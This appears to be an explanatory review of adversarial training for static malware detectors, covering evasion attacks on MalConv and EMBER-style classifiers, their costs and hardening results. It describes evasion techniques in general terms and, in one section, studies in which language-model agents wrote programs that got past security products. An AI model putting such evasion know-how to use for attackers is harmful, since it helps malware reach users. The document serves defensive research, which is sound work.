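# Adversarial training of malware detectors with approximate adversarial examples

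## Malware classifiers, evasion and adversarial training

Malware is software designed to do harm, for instance by stealing data or locking files for ransom. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, hand-written rules that each match a small family of known malicious programs. Signatures rarely catch a new program, even one that does the same things as an old one, so security companies also use machine learning. They train a classifier on a large collection of malicious and benign files, then use it to sort new files. An attacker can often evade the classifier by altering a detected program, without changing its behaviour, until the classifier marks it as benign. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier err.

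Adversarial training is a defence against evasion. The defender produces adversarial examples, labels them correctly and trains the classifier on them along with the ordinary data. The method was developed in image recognition, where such examples take little computation to produce. Evasive malware takes far more work, because the altered program must still run and do its harm. Researchers have therefore tried training on approximate adversarial examples, which are easier to produce but lack something a working evasive program would have. They have then measured how well the resulting detectors withstand real attacks.

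### From a file to a verdict

Some detectors use dynamic analysis, which runs a suspect program in a closed test environment and records what it does. This takes a lot of computing power, and some malware checks for such an environment and behaves differently inside it, as Raff, Barker and colleagues point out in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017). Static analysis examines the file without running it, so a static detector can stop malware before it does anything. Work on adversarial training has mostly concerned static detectors, many built for the Portable Executable (PE) format that Windows uses for programs. A PE file starts with headers that tell the operating system how to load it, followed by sections of code and data.

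*Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned static detector as a single pipeline. The input file is a string of bytes, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Feature extraction turns this string into a feature vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. A model then computes one score from the vector, and the detector labels the file malicious if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Detectors differ most in where their features come from.

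In the older design, experts choose the features. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides such features for 1.1 million Windows files. Its software parses each file and records its size, its header fields, the system functions it imports, the size and randomness of each section, how often each byte value occurs, and some statistics on readable text. This produces 2,351 numbers per file, which Anderson and Roth fed to a model made of 100 decision trees. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) updates the format to 2,568 numbers per file and covers 3.2 million files, including Android, Linux and PDF files.

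A raw-byte detector learns its own features instead of relying on experts to choose them. MalConv, the neural network that Raff and colleagues introduced, takes in a whole file of up to about two million bytes. It first replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers, called an embedding, because byte values have no natural order (65 is no closer in meaning to 66 than to 200) and a byte's meaning depends on its surroundings. The network then passes 128 learned filters over the file in blocks of 500 bytes, keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, and computes the score from those 128 responses. Raff and colleagues chose this design because the contents of a PE file can appear in almost any order. Demetrio and colleagues relate MalConv's weakness against attacks to the same fact that it ignores position, since added bytes can go anywhere as long as the responses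 they produce outweigh those of the original program.

The two designs performed similarly on the same files. With fewer than one benign file in a thousand wrongly flagged, Anderson and Roth's trees caught just under 93% of malware and MalConv caught 92.2%. Training took three hours for the trees and ten days on two graphics processors for MalConv. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces how raw-byte detectors have since developed from networks like MalConv towards Transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Very long inputs are still difficult to handle, according to Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues (2026). MalConv still matters for what follows because attack researchers have studied it extensively and the main experiments on hardening raw-byte detectors start from it.

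### Detection rates and false alarms

The true positive rate is the share of malicious files that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.871, Anderson and Roth's model detected 93% of malware at a false positive rate below 0.1%. Lowering the threshold raised detection above 98% but also raised the false positive rate to almost 1%.

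Researchers usually quote the detection rate at the stricter setting, even though it looks worse, because benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones on an ordinary machine. On a computer with 100,000 benign files, a false positive rate of 1% means 1,000 false alarms, and 0.1% still means 100. Joyce and colleagues observe that many detection tasks call for rates below even 0.1%. In what follows, the clean detection rate is the true positive rate on unaltered malware when the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of benign files. Plain accuracy is much less revealing. The MalConv model that Lucas, Pai and colleagues started with in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* had an accuracy of 98.5% on unseen files and a clean detection rate of 96.1%, and the gap can be much wider in a damaged model.

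An attack evades the detector when it pushes a malicious file's score below the threshold, and the attack success rate is the share of malware samples for which this happens. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues define robustness as one minus the success rate of the most successful attack tested. If a new training method makes the detector worse at separating benign from malicious files, the defender must raise the threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1%, which makes evasion easier. A method that harms detection of unmodified files can therefore reduce robustness too, so each figure is hard to interpret without the other.

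Results on different datasets are hard to compare because the datasets vary in difficulty. Anderson and Roth labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it, and they called their dataset relatively easy for that reason. To get harder cases, Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products had detected at first. Their benchmark classifiers also performed poorly on these files.

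### Evasion, and defences that fell short

An adversarial example is found by searching for a way to evade a particular classifier, whereas malware that escapes detection in the wild may simply be new. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its internal parameters, while in a black-box attack the attacker sees only its outputs. A realised adversarial example is an altered program that exists as a file, still runs and keeps its original behaviour.

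Three attacks are common in work on raw-byte detectors. In-place attacks swap instructions for equivalent ones. Displacement attacks move pieces of code elsewhere in the file and fill the gaps with instructions that have no effect. Append attacks add bytes that never run. For displacement and append attacks, researchers cap how much the file may grow, typically at between 1% and 5%.

Defenders first looked for remedies that did not require producing such files in bulk. They can counter append attacks by blanking out every byte that is not code before classification. This sharply reduces the attack's success with little effect on how benign files are classified, though an attacker can respond by obscuring which bytes are code. Defenders can counter in-place attacks by rewriting each program into a standard form, which undoes the swaps. But they have to know every kind of swap the attacker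 used, and have to take apart and rewrite every file before classifying it, which Lucas, Pai and colleagues doubt is viable in practice. Displacement is hard to undo in the same way, because a defender cannot easily prove that the filler instructions do nothing and are safe to remove.

Random masking, which looked like a more general defense, blanks a random share of a program's code bytes and classifies what is left. This does no harm to the user because the classifier never runs the file. When Lucas and colleagues masked 25% of the code bytes, the result was a poor trade-off. The success rate of displacement attacks fell from 86% to 65%, but the detection rate for unmodified malware also fell, from 96% to 56%.

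### The training objective

Adversarial training attacks the problem at its source, in the parameters of the model. Its standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)$$

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and 𝒟 is the population these pairs come from. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, chosen from the set 𝒮 of allowed changes. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output for the changed input x + δ moves away from the correct label. The model's parameters θ are all the numbers that training adjusts, and 𝔼 is the average over the population.

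In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change to each input that most increases the current model's loss. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses parameters that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over all inputs. Training alternates between the two steps. The defender attacks the current model, adjusts the parameters using the resulting examples, and attacks again, because examples that fooled the old model may not fool the new one. Defenders usually train on unaltered data as well. Lucas, Pai and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the loss on adversarial examples and the loss on unaltered files, and note that the two are usually weighted equally.

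A model with almost no worst-case loss resists every change in 𝒮, including those no one has thought of yet, which is a stronger guarantee than protection against a list of known attacks. The guarantee holds only if 𝒮 contains the changes real attackers can make and the search finds the maximum. The loss found by any particular attack is at best a lower bound on the inner maximum, so a weak attack makes the model look safer during training than it is.

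### Why images are easy and programs are hard

For images, both requirements can be met. Mądry and colleagues let 𝒮 contain every change that alters each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, on the grounds that people will see the same picture. They searched this set with projected gradient descent, which computes how the loss responds to each pixel, moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has passed the limit back within it, and repeats. The loss surface has many separate peaks, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around single images, they found that the peaks had very similar heights, so a single run finds nearly as bad a case as many runs. Even then, adversarial training of a neural network takes eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training, according to a figure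 cited in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022).

*A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (Park and Yener, 2020) compares bytes with pixels. Both are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but adding one to a pixel only changes the picture slightly, while adding one to a byte of code may produce another instruction, a wrong argument to a function, or something the processor cannot execute. Windows will not load a PE file if either of two fields in its oldest header is wrong, and when code is moved, its address references must be updated. The set 𝒮 for programs therefore consists of scattered files that behave the same way as the original, rather than a neat region around it, and no simple distance measure can define it.

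The gradient is also less useful to the attacker. MalConv has a gradient with respect to its byte embedding, but a small step in the best direction usually ends between the points that represent actual bytes. The attacker has to move to one of those points, which may be well beyond the distance over which the gradient is reliable. Changing one byte also changes the gradient for every other byte. A file that fills MalConv's input has about two million positions where a byte could be changed, and nearly all of these changes would break the program.

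With expert-designed features the search becomes easy again, because the attacker can change the numbers in the vector directly. But the search produces only a vector, and the attacker needs a working program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, the set of possible feature vectors, from the problem space, the set of actual objects such as programs. Feature extraction maps programs to vectors, but in general there is no inverse map from vectors to programs. This is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. The EMBER features have no inverse for two reasons. Many different files can share one vector, because counting byte values discards their order and the imported functions share a limited number of slots. Many vectors also correspond to no file. For example, the shares of the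 256 byte values must add up to one, so no file has a vector in which they add up to 1.1.

An attacker who wants a particular feature vector can at best look for a program whose vector is close to it. Adding a call to a system function, for example, may require valid arguments and supporting code, each of which changes further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If the attacker aims for the vector x + δ, the finished program has the vector x + δ + η, where η represents the side effects. The side effects are not chosen by following a gradient, so they may help or hinder the evasion, and the attacker generally cannot compute them in advance.

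In the same paper, Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evasive program can exist only if an evasive feature vector exists within the limits that the domain places on features. This favours the defender, because a detector that resisted every allowed change to its feature vectors would also resist every real evasive program, without anyone having to build one. The result is the best theoretical case for training on vectors alone. However, the limits must be wide enough to include every effect that real changes have on the features, including side effects, and with wide limits some of the training effort goes to vectors that no program could have. The detector must also resist every allowed change, whereas training makes it resistant to the changes that the search happened to find.

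### Conditions for a realistic attack

For a changed program to count as a real threat, Pierazzi and colleagues require four things:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to make the change automatically with the means assumed. An attacker may, for example, be able to add code to a program but not safely remove any.
- **Preserved semantics.** The program must still do what it did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by a set of tests that both versions must pass.
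- **Plausibility.** The result must look like a normal member of its kind to a person who inspects it. This is hard to automate and often needs human judges.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive whatever the defender does to the file before classification, such as removing code that never runs.

Published attacks meet these conditions to varying degrees. Pierazzi and colleagues point to an Android attack that added entries to an app's list of permissions. The app kept working, but a defender could remove the additions by looking for permissions that the app never used. Lucas, Pai and colleagues concede that the displacement and append attacks have no explicit standard for plausibility or preprocessing and rely on the cap on file growth instead. The attacks used to measure robustness are therefore somewhat idealised.

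A training example has to meet fewer requirements than an attack, because nobody will run or inspect it. It only has to move the model's parameters in a useful direction. The four conditions matter to the defender because they define 𝒮, the changes that the detector will eventually face, but how closely the training examples have to satisfy them is an empirical question. Dyrmishi and colleagues present the choice as a trade-off between realism and the amount of computation required.

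Researchers have reduced the computation in four ways. They can run a real attack and stop it early, which yields working programs that may be only partly disguised. These programs belong to 𝒮, but the search may not reach the maximum. They can overwrite the bytes that most influence the detector and accept that the file no longer runs, which makes the search fast but allows results outside 𝒮. They can change feature vectors instead of programs, either freely within some distance or under rules that exclude impossible combinations. Or they can simulate valid program changes by estimating how each would alter the detector's input without building the new file, hoping to stay close to 𝒮 with much less computation.

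## What a working evasive program costs to make

Each of these shortcuts skips part of the work of making a realised adversarial example. Someone first has to design changes that preserve a program's behaviour. Software then has to analyse each file to find where the changes can go, search for a combination that lowers the detector's score far enough, and check that the result still runs. Designers do most of their work once, but the software has to repeat its steps for every file. Published timings mostly cover the analysis and the search.

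### Design, analysis, search and checking

Dyrmishi and colleagues count engineering effort separately from running time. To alter feature vectors, an attacker can use projected gradient descent from a standard software library and only has to prepare the data. If the altered vectors must also obey rules about which values can occur together, a domain expert usually has to write those rules as formulas. Designers of an attack on actual programs need extensive experiments to check that its changes meet the conditions for realism. They also have to work inside an isolated virtual machine, since live malware could damage their systems.

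Even a finished tool takes effort to reuse. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, ran five existing attack tools on a 64-core server to build a public collection of 77,943 altered malware files. The tools depended on different and often outdated software libraries, and some had bugs or hung. Košťál and Jureček wrote a program that restarted a job after ten minutes without activity and abandoned it if it froze again. They also split the input into between 2,000 and 4,000 parts so that each failure would lose only a few files. One tool failed silently in nearly 3,000 cases, returning either the original file or the same output it had produced for other inputs.

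Attacks that alter code start by disassembling the file, which means turning its bytes back into processor instructions and working out how the program moves between them. Disassembly fails on many files, such as packed malware, whose code stays compressed or encrypted until it runs. Lucas, Pai and colleagues could attack only unpacked 32-bit programs that their disassembler could handle and that MalConv already classified correctly with high confidence. About 63% of the malicious files and 28% of the benign files in their training data qualified. A defender who trains on such attacks therefore gets no adversarial examples from a large part of the training data.

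The search then tries changes and keeps the useful ones. Consulting the detector adds little time. Lucas, Pai and colleagues compared displacement attacks guided by the detector's gradient with attacks that made the same kinds of change at random. The guided attacks took at most about 20% longer, so most of the computation evidently goes into producing valid changes.

A search can also fail to find any evasive version. *Phantomware* (2026) gives a short proof that no attack can guarantee one for every pairing of detector and malware, because for some pairings none exists. The proof does not show that such pairings are common. But a defender who relies on attacks for training data cannot fully control how many examples they produce or how varied those examples are, and also spends computing time on searches that fail.

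The step researchers most often skip is checking that the altered program still works. *MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) does test each evasive file's behaviour after the search. If the behaviour has changed, the system returns the original to the queue and restarts the search. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started each of their altered Android apps on an emulator. This could reveal serious damage, but an automated test like this cannot follow every path through an app. Fuller tests require dynamic analysis, which *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) describes as slow and technically demanding.

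The alternative is to use only changes that should be harmless by design. Lucas, Pai and colleagues did this, and their attacks never run the altered file. The assumption is reasonable but sometimes fails. Park and Yener describe an early attack whose supposedly safe edits still broke some Windows programs, because those programs used the file format in unusual ways. Lucas, Pai and colleagues found that the attack code they had inherited occasionally changed the same bytes twice, which may have broken some files. Košťál and Jureček did not test whether their 77,943 files still worked. The times that follow are therefore best read as the time needed to make a program that should work, not including the extra time needed to prove that it does.

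### Why two of the byte-level attacks are slow

The in-place attack leaves a program's length unchanged. It can replace instructions with equivalents and reorder instructions that do not depend on each other. To edit safely, the attack software must track what the surrounding code relies on, so it works through the program one function at a time. It generates possible edits and checks each against the detector's gradient, keeping only those whose new bytes move the file's embedding in a direction that raises the detector's loss. One pass through all the functions is an iteration, and researchers allow up to 200 iterations when testing a finished detector.

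The displacement attack scans the code in the same way. To move a block of instructions, it has to redirect the program to the block's new position and back without disturbing anything else. It can fill the gap with whichever do-nothing instructions most mislead the detector, which gives it much more freedom than the in-place attack has. This probably explains much of why displacement attacks succeeded 90% of the time against the undefended MalConv, while in-place attacks succeeded only 26% of the time.

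The append attack needs almost no code analysis, because the bytes it adds never run and so can take any value. It uses the detector's gradient to adjust all the added bytes at once, replaces each result with the nearest valid byte value, and repeats. It too may take up to 200 rounds, but each round is mostly neural-network arithmetic. The attack succeeded 84% of the time against the same detector.

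### Why the measured times differ

In the early experiments that Lucas, Pai and colleagues cite, the in-place attack averaged 4,424 seconds (about 74 minutes) per file. By 2024, Lucas, Lin and colleagues measured 908 seconds for the in-place attack, 487 for the displacement attack and about 5 for the append attack, again with up to 200 iterations.

Better code probably accounts for much of the drop from 4,424 to 908 seconds. Between the two measurements, Lucas, Pai and colleagues found that some attacks ran for days because the software handled rare cases badly, and they removed unnecessary computation. Different hardware may also have contributed.

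File size also matters. The early experiments used files of at most 512 kilobytes, while the training collection included files of up to 5 megabytes. Before the code was fixed, in-place attacks on that collection took an average of 2,116 seconds, even with a limit of five iterations. This was almost half as long as in the early experiments, with at most a fortieth of the iterations allowed there.

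The average also depends on the detector, because an attack stops when it succeeds and otherwise runs until it reaches its limit. In the early experiments, most displacement attacks succeeded in the first iteration, while only about a third of the successful in-place attacks did so within five. The average per attempt therefore understates the computation needed for each successful in-place attack. Combining the 2024 times with the success rates against the undefended MalConv gives roughly an hour of computation per success for the in-place attack, nine minutes for displacement and six seconds for the append attack. These figures are rough because the times and success rates come from different experiments.

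Dyrmishi and colleagues timed a different kind of attack, on a detector that reads feature vectors. AIMED, which modifies Windows program files without access to the detector's gradient, took 45.3 seconds per example. Projected gradient descent on the feature vector took 0.002 seconds. AIMED therefore took 22,650 times as long, although 0.002 is a rounded figure and the true ratio could be anywhere between about 18,000 and 30,000. Malware is an extreme case. In the same study, realistic attacks on text classifiers took four to five times as long as an unrealistic one, and a realistic attack on a detector of botnet traffic (messages between hijacked computers) took eight times as long.

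Building a working program accounts for only part of the gap, because searching by trial and error is itself slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues also timed MoEvA2, an evolutionary search that changes feature vectors under rules about which values are possible. It never produces a file, yet it took 36 seconds per example, four-fifths as long as AIMED. A defender who gives up working programs but keeps a search of this kind may save very little time.

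### Thirty-one years for one pass through the data

A detector learns from its training data in batches. In the experiments of Lucas, Pai and colleagues each batch held eight files, four of them unaltered and four adversarial, and one pass through the data took 55,000 batches. At the early speed of the in-place attack, the adversarial half of a single batch would take 4 × 4,424 = 17,696 seconds, or nearly five hours. For the whole pass:

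$$4{,}424\ \text{seconds} \times 4 \times 55{,}000 = 973{,}280{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 31\ \text{years}$$

This calculation assumes that one worker runs the attacks one after another. More workers reduce the waiting time, but the total computation stays the same. Lucas, Pai and colleagues had over 140 workers on thirteen servers, and even with 140 running at once, the attacks would take about 80 days. The calculation also applies an average from small files to a collection that includes much larger ones, so the original code would probably have taken longer.

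One pass needs 220,000 adversarial examples. The table applies the same calculation to the other measured times. The totals are only illustrative because the attacks were timed on different detectors and files.

| Method | Average time per example | Time for 220,000 examples in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| In-place attack, early experiments | 4,424 seconds | 31 years |
| In-place attack, 2024 | 908 seconds | 6.3 years |
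| Displacement attack, 2024 | 487 seconds | 3.4 years |
| AIMED | 45.3 seconds | 115 days |
| Append attack, 2024 | about 5 seconds | 13 days |
| Gradient change to a feature vector | 0.002 seconds | 7 minutes |

Nobody trained a detector with the full amount of computation in the top row. Lucas, Pai and colleagues made training feasible with faster code, many parallel workers and attacks that stopped after a few iterations. Lucas, Lin and colleagues later estimated that training each of those detectors took between one million and 40 million seconds of processor time, or 12 to 463 CPU-days (a CPU-day is one processor working for a day). The time depended on the type of attack, the limit on iterations and the number of batches. The detector that best resisted all three attacks took about 174 CPU-days to train. Testing a finished detector took another 1 to 35 CPU-days.

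Even with the shortened attacks, the most computationally demanding detector took more than a year of processor time to train. A well-equipped laboratory can manage that by running many processors at once. That much computation is harder to justify if the detector needs regular retraining to keep up with new malware, or if the developers want to compare dozens of training settings.

### One file against a continuing supply

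An attacker who already has a piece of malware may need only one altered version that works. At the 2024 speed, each attempt with the in-place attack takes about fifteen minutes, so the attacker can make several. The defender needs 220,000 examples for one pass through the data and cannot produce them all in advance, because the detector changes throughout training. In Lucas, Pai and colleagues' system, each worker fetched the latest version of the detector before starting an attack.

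Training also slows as the detector improves, because each example takes longer to make. Early in training, attacks often succeeded within the first few iterations. Later, against the hardened detector, they almost always used every iteration allowed. The time per example rises roughly in line with the number of iterations.

Attackers can reuse work across many files. Song and colleagues saved the changes that had fooled a detector and tried them again on other malware. After they removed the changes that made no difference, one or two were usually enough. Pierazzi and colleagues did much of their work in advance by collecting pieces of code from benign Android apps and measuring how each affected the detector's features. They could then produce an evasive app in a few minutes on average, although running all their experiments took about a month. Defenders can also reuse changes, but they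 benefit less because more copies of a change do little to improve a detector that has already learned to recognise it.

The defender does have some advantages. The defender knows the detector's parameters and can use its gradient, whereas an attacker facing a commercial product usually sees only a verdict. One hardened detector can also protect a very large number of computers, so 174 CPU-days of training may be little computation per customer.

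Success against a research classifier also does not reliably predict success against a commercial product. Song and colleagues fooled two machine-learning detectors with 74% to 97% of their samples, but commercial antivirus products with only 32% to 48%. Evasive files often transferred from one machine-learning classifier to another, at rates above 80%, but fewer than 7% transferred between those classifiers and the commercial products. An attacker who practises on a freely available model may therefore have to start again on a commercial product.

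Published collections of altered malware could save defenders some work at the start of training, but defenders would still need a fresh supply because a fixed collection does not change as the detector's weaknesses do. The collection that Košťál and Jureček released would cover about a third of one pass on the scale above. Its files were selected mainly for their ability to fool a classifier trained on the 2018 EMBER data. In the larger half of the collection, that classifier had detected only 42% of the original files, and 98% of those escaped detection once altered. The newer EMBER2024 classifier was harder to fool, and most of the ten leading antivirus products in the study resisted the altered files well.

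### Language models and the cost of evasion

Language models could lower the attacker's costs, especially for the skilled labour of design and debugging. The most direct recent evidence is *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which tested five small, inexpensive models against six security products. It gave language-model agents (models that can write, test and revise programs) a piece of attack code and asked for a program that would run it on a Windows computer without the installed security product stopping it. The agents succeeded in 71 of 90 runs, or 79%. Standard versions of the same attack code, made without an agent, got through in 3 of 18 tests.

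The successful runs took modest amounts of time and computation. For the two models that Yuan and colleagues studied in more detail, these runs took 16 and 31 minutes on average and used about 1.5 million and 4.8 million tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. In 58 of the 71 successes, the agent needed only one test against the target product. When the researchers retested the 71 programs one to four weeks later, after the products had had time to update, 62 still worked.

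Part of this success came from human expertise, because the agents could draw on a collection of published evasion techniques. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the collection, one model's successes fell from 17 of 18 runs to 13, and the other's from 15 to 9. The test was also lenient in counting a product as evaded when it raised an alert but did not block the program.

The agents wrote new programs to get past complete security products, which also watch what a program does as it runs. Adversarial training is meant to resist a different kind of attack, which alters existing malware to fool a static classifier. The results show that cheap models can do skilled evasion work in under an hour, but not how much less this costs than hiring a human expert or running an older automated attack.

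*LLMalMorph* (2025) comes closer to altering existing malware. In this study a language model rewrote the source code of malware, which limits the method to attackers who have that code. Some of the new versions were detected less often, but many changes damaged the program. On the study's own measure of preserved function, scores ranged from about 31.5% to 75%, depending on the malware. People had to repair some of the versions by hand, though this took less than two minutes on average. The model seems to have saved labour in writing the changes, but checking whether they worked remained a problem.

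Neither study compared the effort of fooling the same static detector with and without a language model, so there is still no dependable figure for the saving. Sixteen minutes with a cheap model may be an improvement on days of expert work for an attacker who wants a single file, but it would be no improvement for a defender who wants training data. At that rate, producing 220,000 examples in sequence would take 6.7 years, slightly longer than with the in-place attack of 2024.

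## Training on shortened versions of real attacks

Stopping a real attack early saves computation and should still yield a working program. Lucas, Pai and colleagues tried this in 2023, when nobody had yet trained a raw-byte detector on attacks that rewrite program code. They shortened the attacks used in training, then tested the detectors against the full-length versions.

### The data and the training system

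The dataset, VTFeed, contains 278,316 Windows programs of up to 5 megabytes each. All first appeared in 2020 on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products. A file counted as malicious if at least 40 products flagged it and as benign if none did, and the dataset excludes files in between. The two classes are almost equal in size. About a quarter of the malware belongs to one family, VirLock, so the malicious half is less varied than one might expect from its size.

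The researchers disassembled 126,009 files that met the conditions for the in-place and displacement attacks, whereas earlier work on these attacks had altered only 200. Using more files reduces the risk that the detector succeeds by memorisation. A detector trained on many altered copies of a few programs could memorise the parts that the attacks never change, and so recognise every adversarial example without learning anything about evasion. The training set had 101,164 eligible files, and each supplied about two adversarial examples on average in one full pass. About 31,000 of these files were benign programs, which the attacks altered to look malicious.

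Fixes to the attack code cut the average time of a five-iteration in-place attack from 2,116 seconds to 132, and that of the equivalent displacement attack from 233 seconds to 63. In tests, the faster attacks still fooled the undefended detector about as often as before. With the attacks running in parallel, a full pass through the data took between one and ten days instead of several months.

Lucas, Pai and colleagues started every training run from the same MalConv model, which the attacks had defeated in earlier work. Any gain in robustness therefore came from the adversarial training rather than a new design or new data. They added the output of each shortened attack to the training batch whether or not it had fooled the detector. They compared 13 attack settings and saved a copy of each model after 10,000, 25,000 and 55,000 batches, which gave them 39 detectors to test.

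### How they tested the detectors

The researchers tested each detector against attacks on the same 100 malicious files, none of which it had seen in training. They used the in-place attack, as well as the displacement and append attacks at budgets of 1%, 3% and 5%. Each attack ran for up to 200 iterations, and they repeated it five times because chance affects the outcome. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 0.1% of benign files. All 100 files were smaller than 512 kilobytes, so that a displacement attack could not succeed just by pushing malicious code past the end of a detector's input. The figures below for displacement and append attacks are averages over the three budgets unless a budget is given.

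The five repetitions reduce the noise from the attacks, but not from the choice of files. With only 100 files, a difference of three or four percentage points between two trained detectors could easily be due to chance. Most of the effects in the study are much larger.

### Fewer iterations

Lucas, Pai and colleagues generated training examples by stopping the in-place and displacement attacks after 1, 3, 5 or 10 iterations. The table shows the time per training example and the success of the full 200-iteration attack on the trained detector. A dash marks a value the study does not report.

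| Iterations in training | Displacement: time per example | Displacement: attack success | In-place: time per example | In-place: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 90% | – | 26% |
| 1 | 28 seconds | 30% | – | 18% |
| 3 | 45 seconds | 16% | – | – |
| 5 | 63 seconds | 13% | 132 seconds | – |
| 10 | 101 seconds | 9% | – | 7% |

The success rates for trained detectors appear to be averages over the three saved copies of each model. The lowest success rates against any single detector were 5% for displacement attacks and 6% for in-place attacks. Both detectors had trained on ten-iteration attacks for all 55,000 batches.

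Training on one iteration of displacement removed two-thirds of the attacker's successes, which is consistent with the attack usually succeeding on its first pass. Going from one iteration to three added 17 seconds per example and lowered the attacker's success rate by another 14 points, while going from three to ten added 56 seconds and lowered it by only 7 more.

The returns shrink quickly in percentage points, but they look larger when measured by how many files an attacker must try. At a success rate of 30%, an attacker needs to try about three malicious files to get one past the detector, and at 9% about eleven. For a full pass, the ten-iteration examples would take about 257 CPU-days to produce and the one-iteration examples about 71. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much the defender gains from the attacker's extra failures.

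The in-place attack benefits more clearly from extra iterations. It combines four kinds of code change, and some combinations arise only after several passes, so training on single passes leaves them out. Training on one iteration of the in-place attack lowered its success rate modestly, from 26% to 18%. Training on one iteration of the displacement attack instead lowered it almost as much, to 19%.

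### Smaller budgets

Displacement and append attacks become stronger as the file is allowed to grow. Displacement succeeded against the undefended detector 78% of the time when the file could grow by up to 1%, and 99% of the time when it could grow by up to 5%. Lucas, Pai and colleagues tested whether training on small changes prepares a detector for large ones by training some detectors only on 1% examples and others on a mixture of 1%, 3% and 5% examples.

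The budget used in training made little difference for displacement attacks. Detectors trained only on 1% examples let through 20% of these attacks, compared with 16% for those trained on all three budgets. Training only on 1% examples also lowered the clean detection rate slightly less, to 95.5% after a full pass instead of 95.0%.

For append attacks, training with the larger budgets badly damaged the detector. Including 3% and 5% examples cut the clean detection rate from 96% to 17%, because keeping false alarms at 0.1% now required a threshold so high that most unaltered malware scored below it. Attack success rose to 94% for all three attacks, including the in-place attack, which had succeeded only 26% of the time before any adversarial training. The attacks had hardly improved, and their success rose because the detector now missed most malware even when it was unaltered.

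Training on 1% append examples avoided this collapse and reduced the append attack's success from 84% to 30%. Lucas, Pai and colleagues concluded from such results that an attacker could not easily defeat the training by raising the budget. A year later, Lucas, Lin and colleagues published figures for individual budgets, which show that training on small changes helped against larger ones but that the attack still succeeded much more often with a larger budget. Against the most robust of the append-trained detectors, it succeeded 19% of the time with a 1% budget, 37% with 3% and 50% with 5%, compared with 65%, 90% and 95% against the undefended detector.

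Adversarial training worked less well in a test on a deployed system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes adversarial training of Magika, a model that identifies file types. The training helped when the attacker could change only a few bytes (five, for example), but attacks still succeeded as the permitted number grew. Two differences may explain the weaker result. The training examples targeted a fixed public copy of the model, so they did not adapt to the new model's weaknesses as it learned. Five bytes is also a tiny change, whereas 1% of a 500-kilobyte program is about 5,000 bytes. Even the "low-budget" examples in the 2023 study contained large blocks of misleading content.

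### Fewer batches

A defender can also save computation by producing fewer examples, because most of the robustness came early in training. Displacement training reduced the success rate of displacement attacks from 90% to 21% in the first 10,000 batches, less than a fifth of a full pass, and the remaining 45,000 batches reduced it only to 14%. Over the same two periods, in-place training reduced the success rate of in-place attacks from 26% to 15% and then to 10%, and append training reduced that of append attacks from 84% to 35% and then to 30%.

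Clean detection followed the opposite course, with a sharp drop from the original 96.1% and then a slow recovery.

| Training examples | Clean detection after 10,000 batches | After 25,000 | After 55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-place | 92.4% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Displacement | 89.8% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Append, 1% budget | 84.4% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| All three attacks | 83.8% | 89.1% | 91.2% |

The in-place and displacement rows are averages over the four iteration limits, which made almost no difference to clean detection. After a full pass, the rates for displacement training ranged from 94.6% to 95.0%. Shortening the attacks therefore saves computation without visibly harming clean detection. Stopping training early also saves computation but lowers clean detection. A displacement-trained detector misses 10.2% of unaltered malware after 10,000 batches, compared with 3.9% before adversarial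 training began.

Lucas, Pai and colleagues took this as a reason to train for longer, but the detector may not need more adversarial examples to recover. Every batch also contained four unaltered files, and the study did not test whether the later improvement came mainly from those. If it did, a defender could produce 40,000 adversarial examples, stop running the attacks, and continue training on unaltered files, which takes almost no computation by comparison. However, the detector might gradually lose its robustness during this later training.

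### Random changes instead of guided ones

In image recognition, developers often make classifiers more reliable by training them on randomly cropped, rotated or brightened pictures. The equivalent for malware is to apply the attack's changes at random, without using the detector's gradient to choose among them. The defender would not have to attack the current model, and could use the same altered files to train any number of detectors.

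Training on random changes worked badly. After a full pass of training on random displacement changes, with up to five iterations each, the real displacement attack still succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 13% after training on guided changes with the same limit. Training on files with random bytes added to the end reduced the append attack's success rate only from 84% to 79%, whereas training with optimised bytes had reduced it to 30%.

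Training on random in-place changes gave no protection, and the attack still succeeded 26% of the time after 25,000 batches. These examples also took longer to make, at 478 seconds each compared with 132 for the guided version. For the other two attacks, omitting guidance saves little time.

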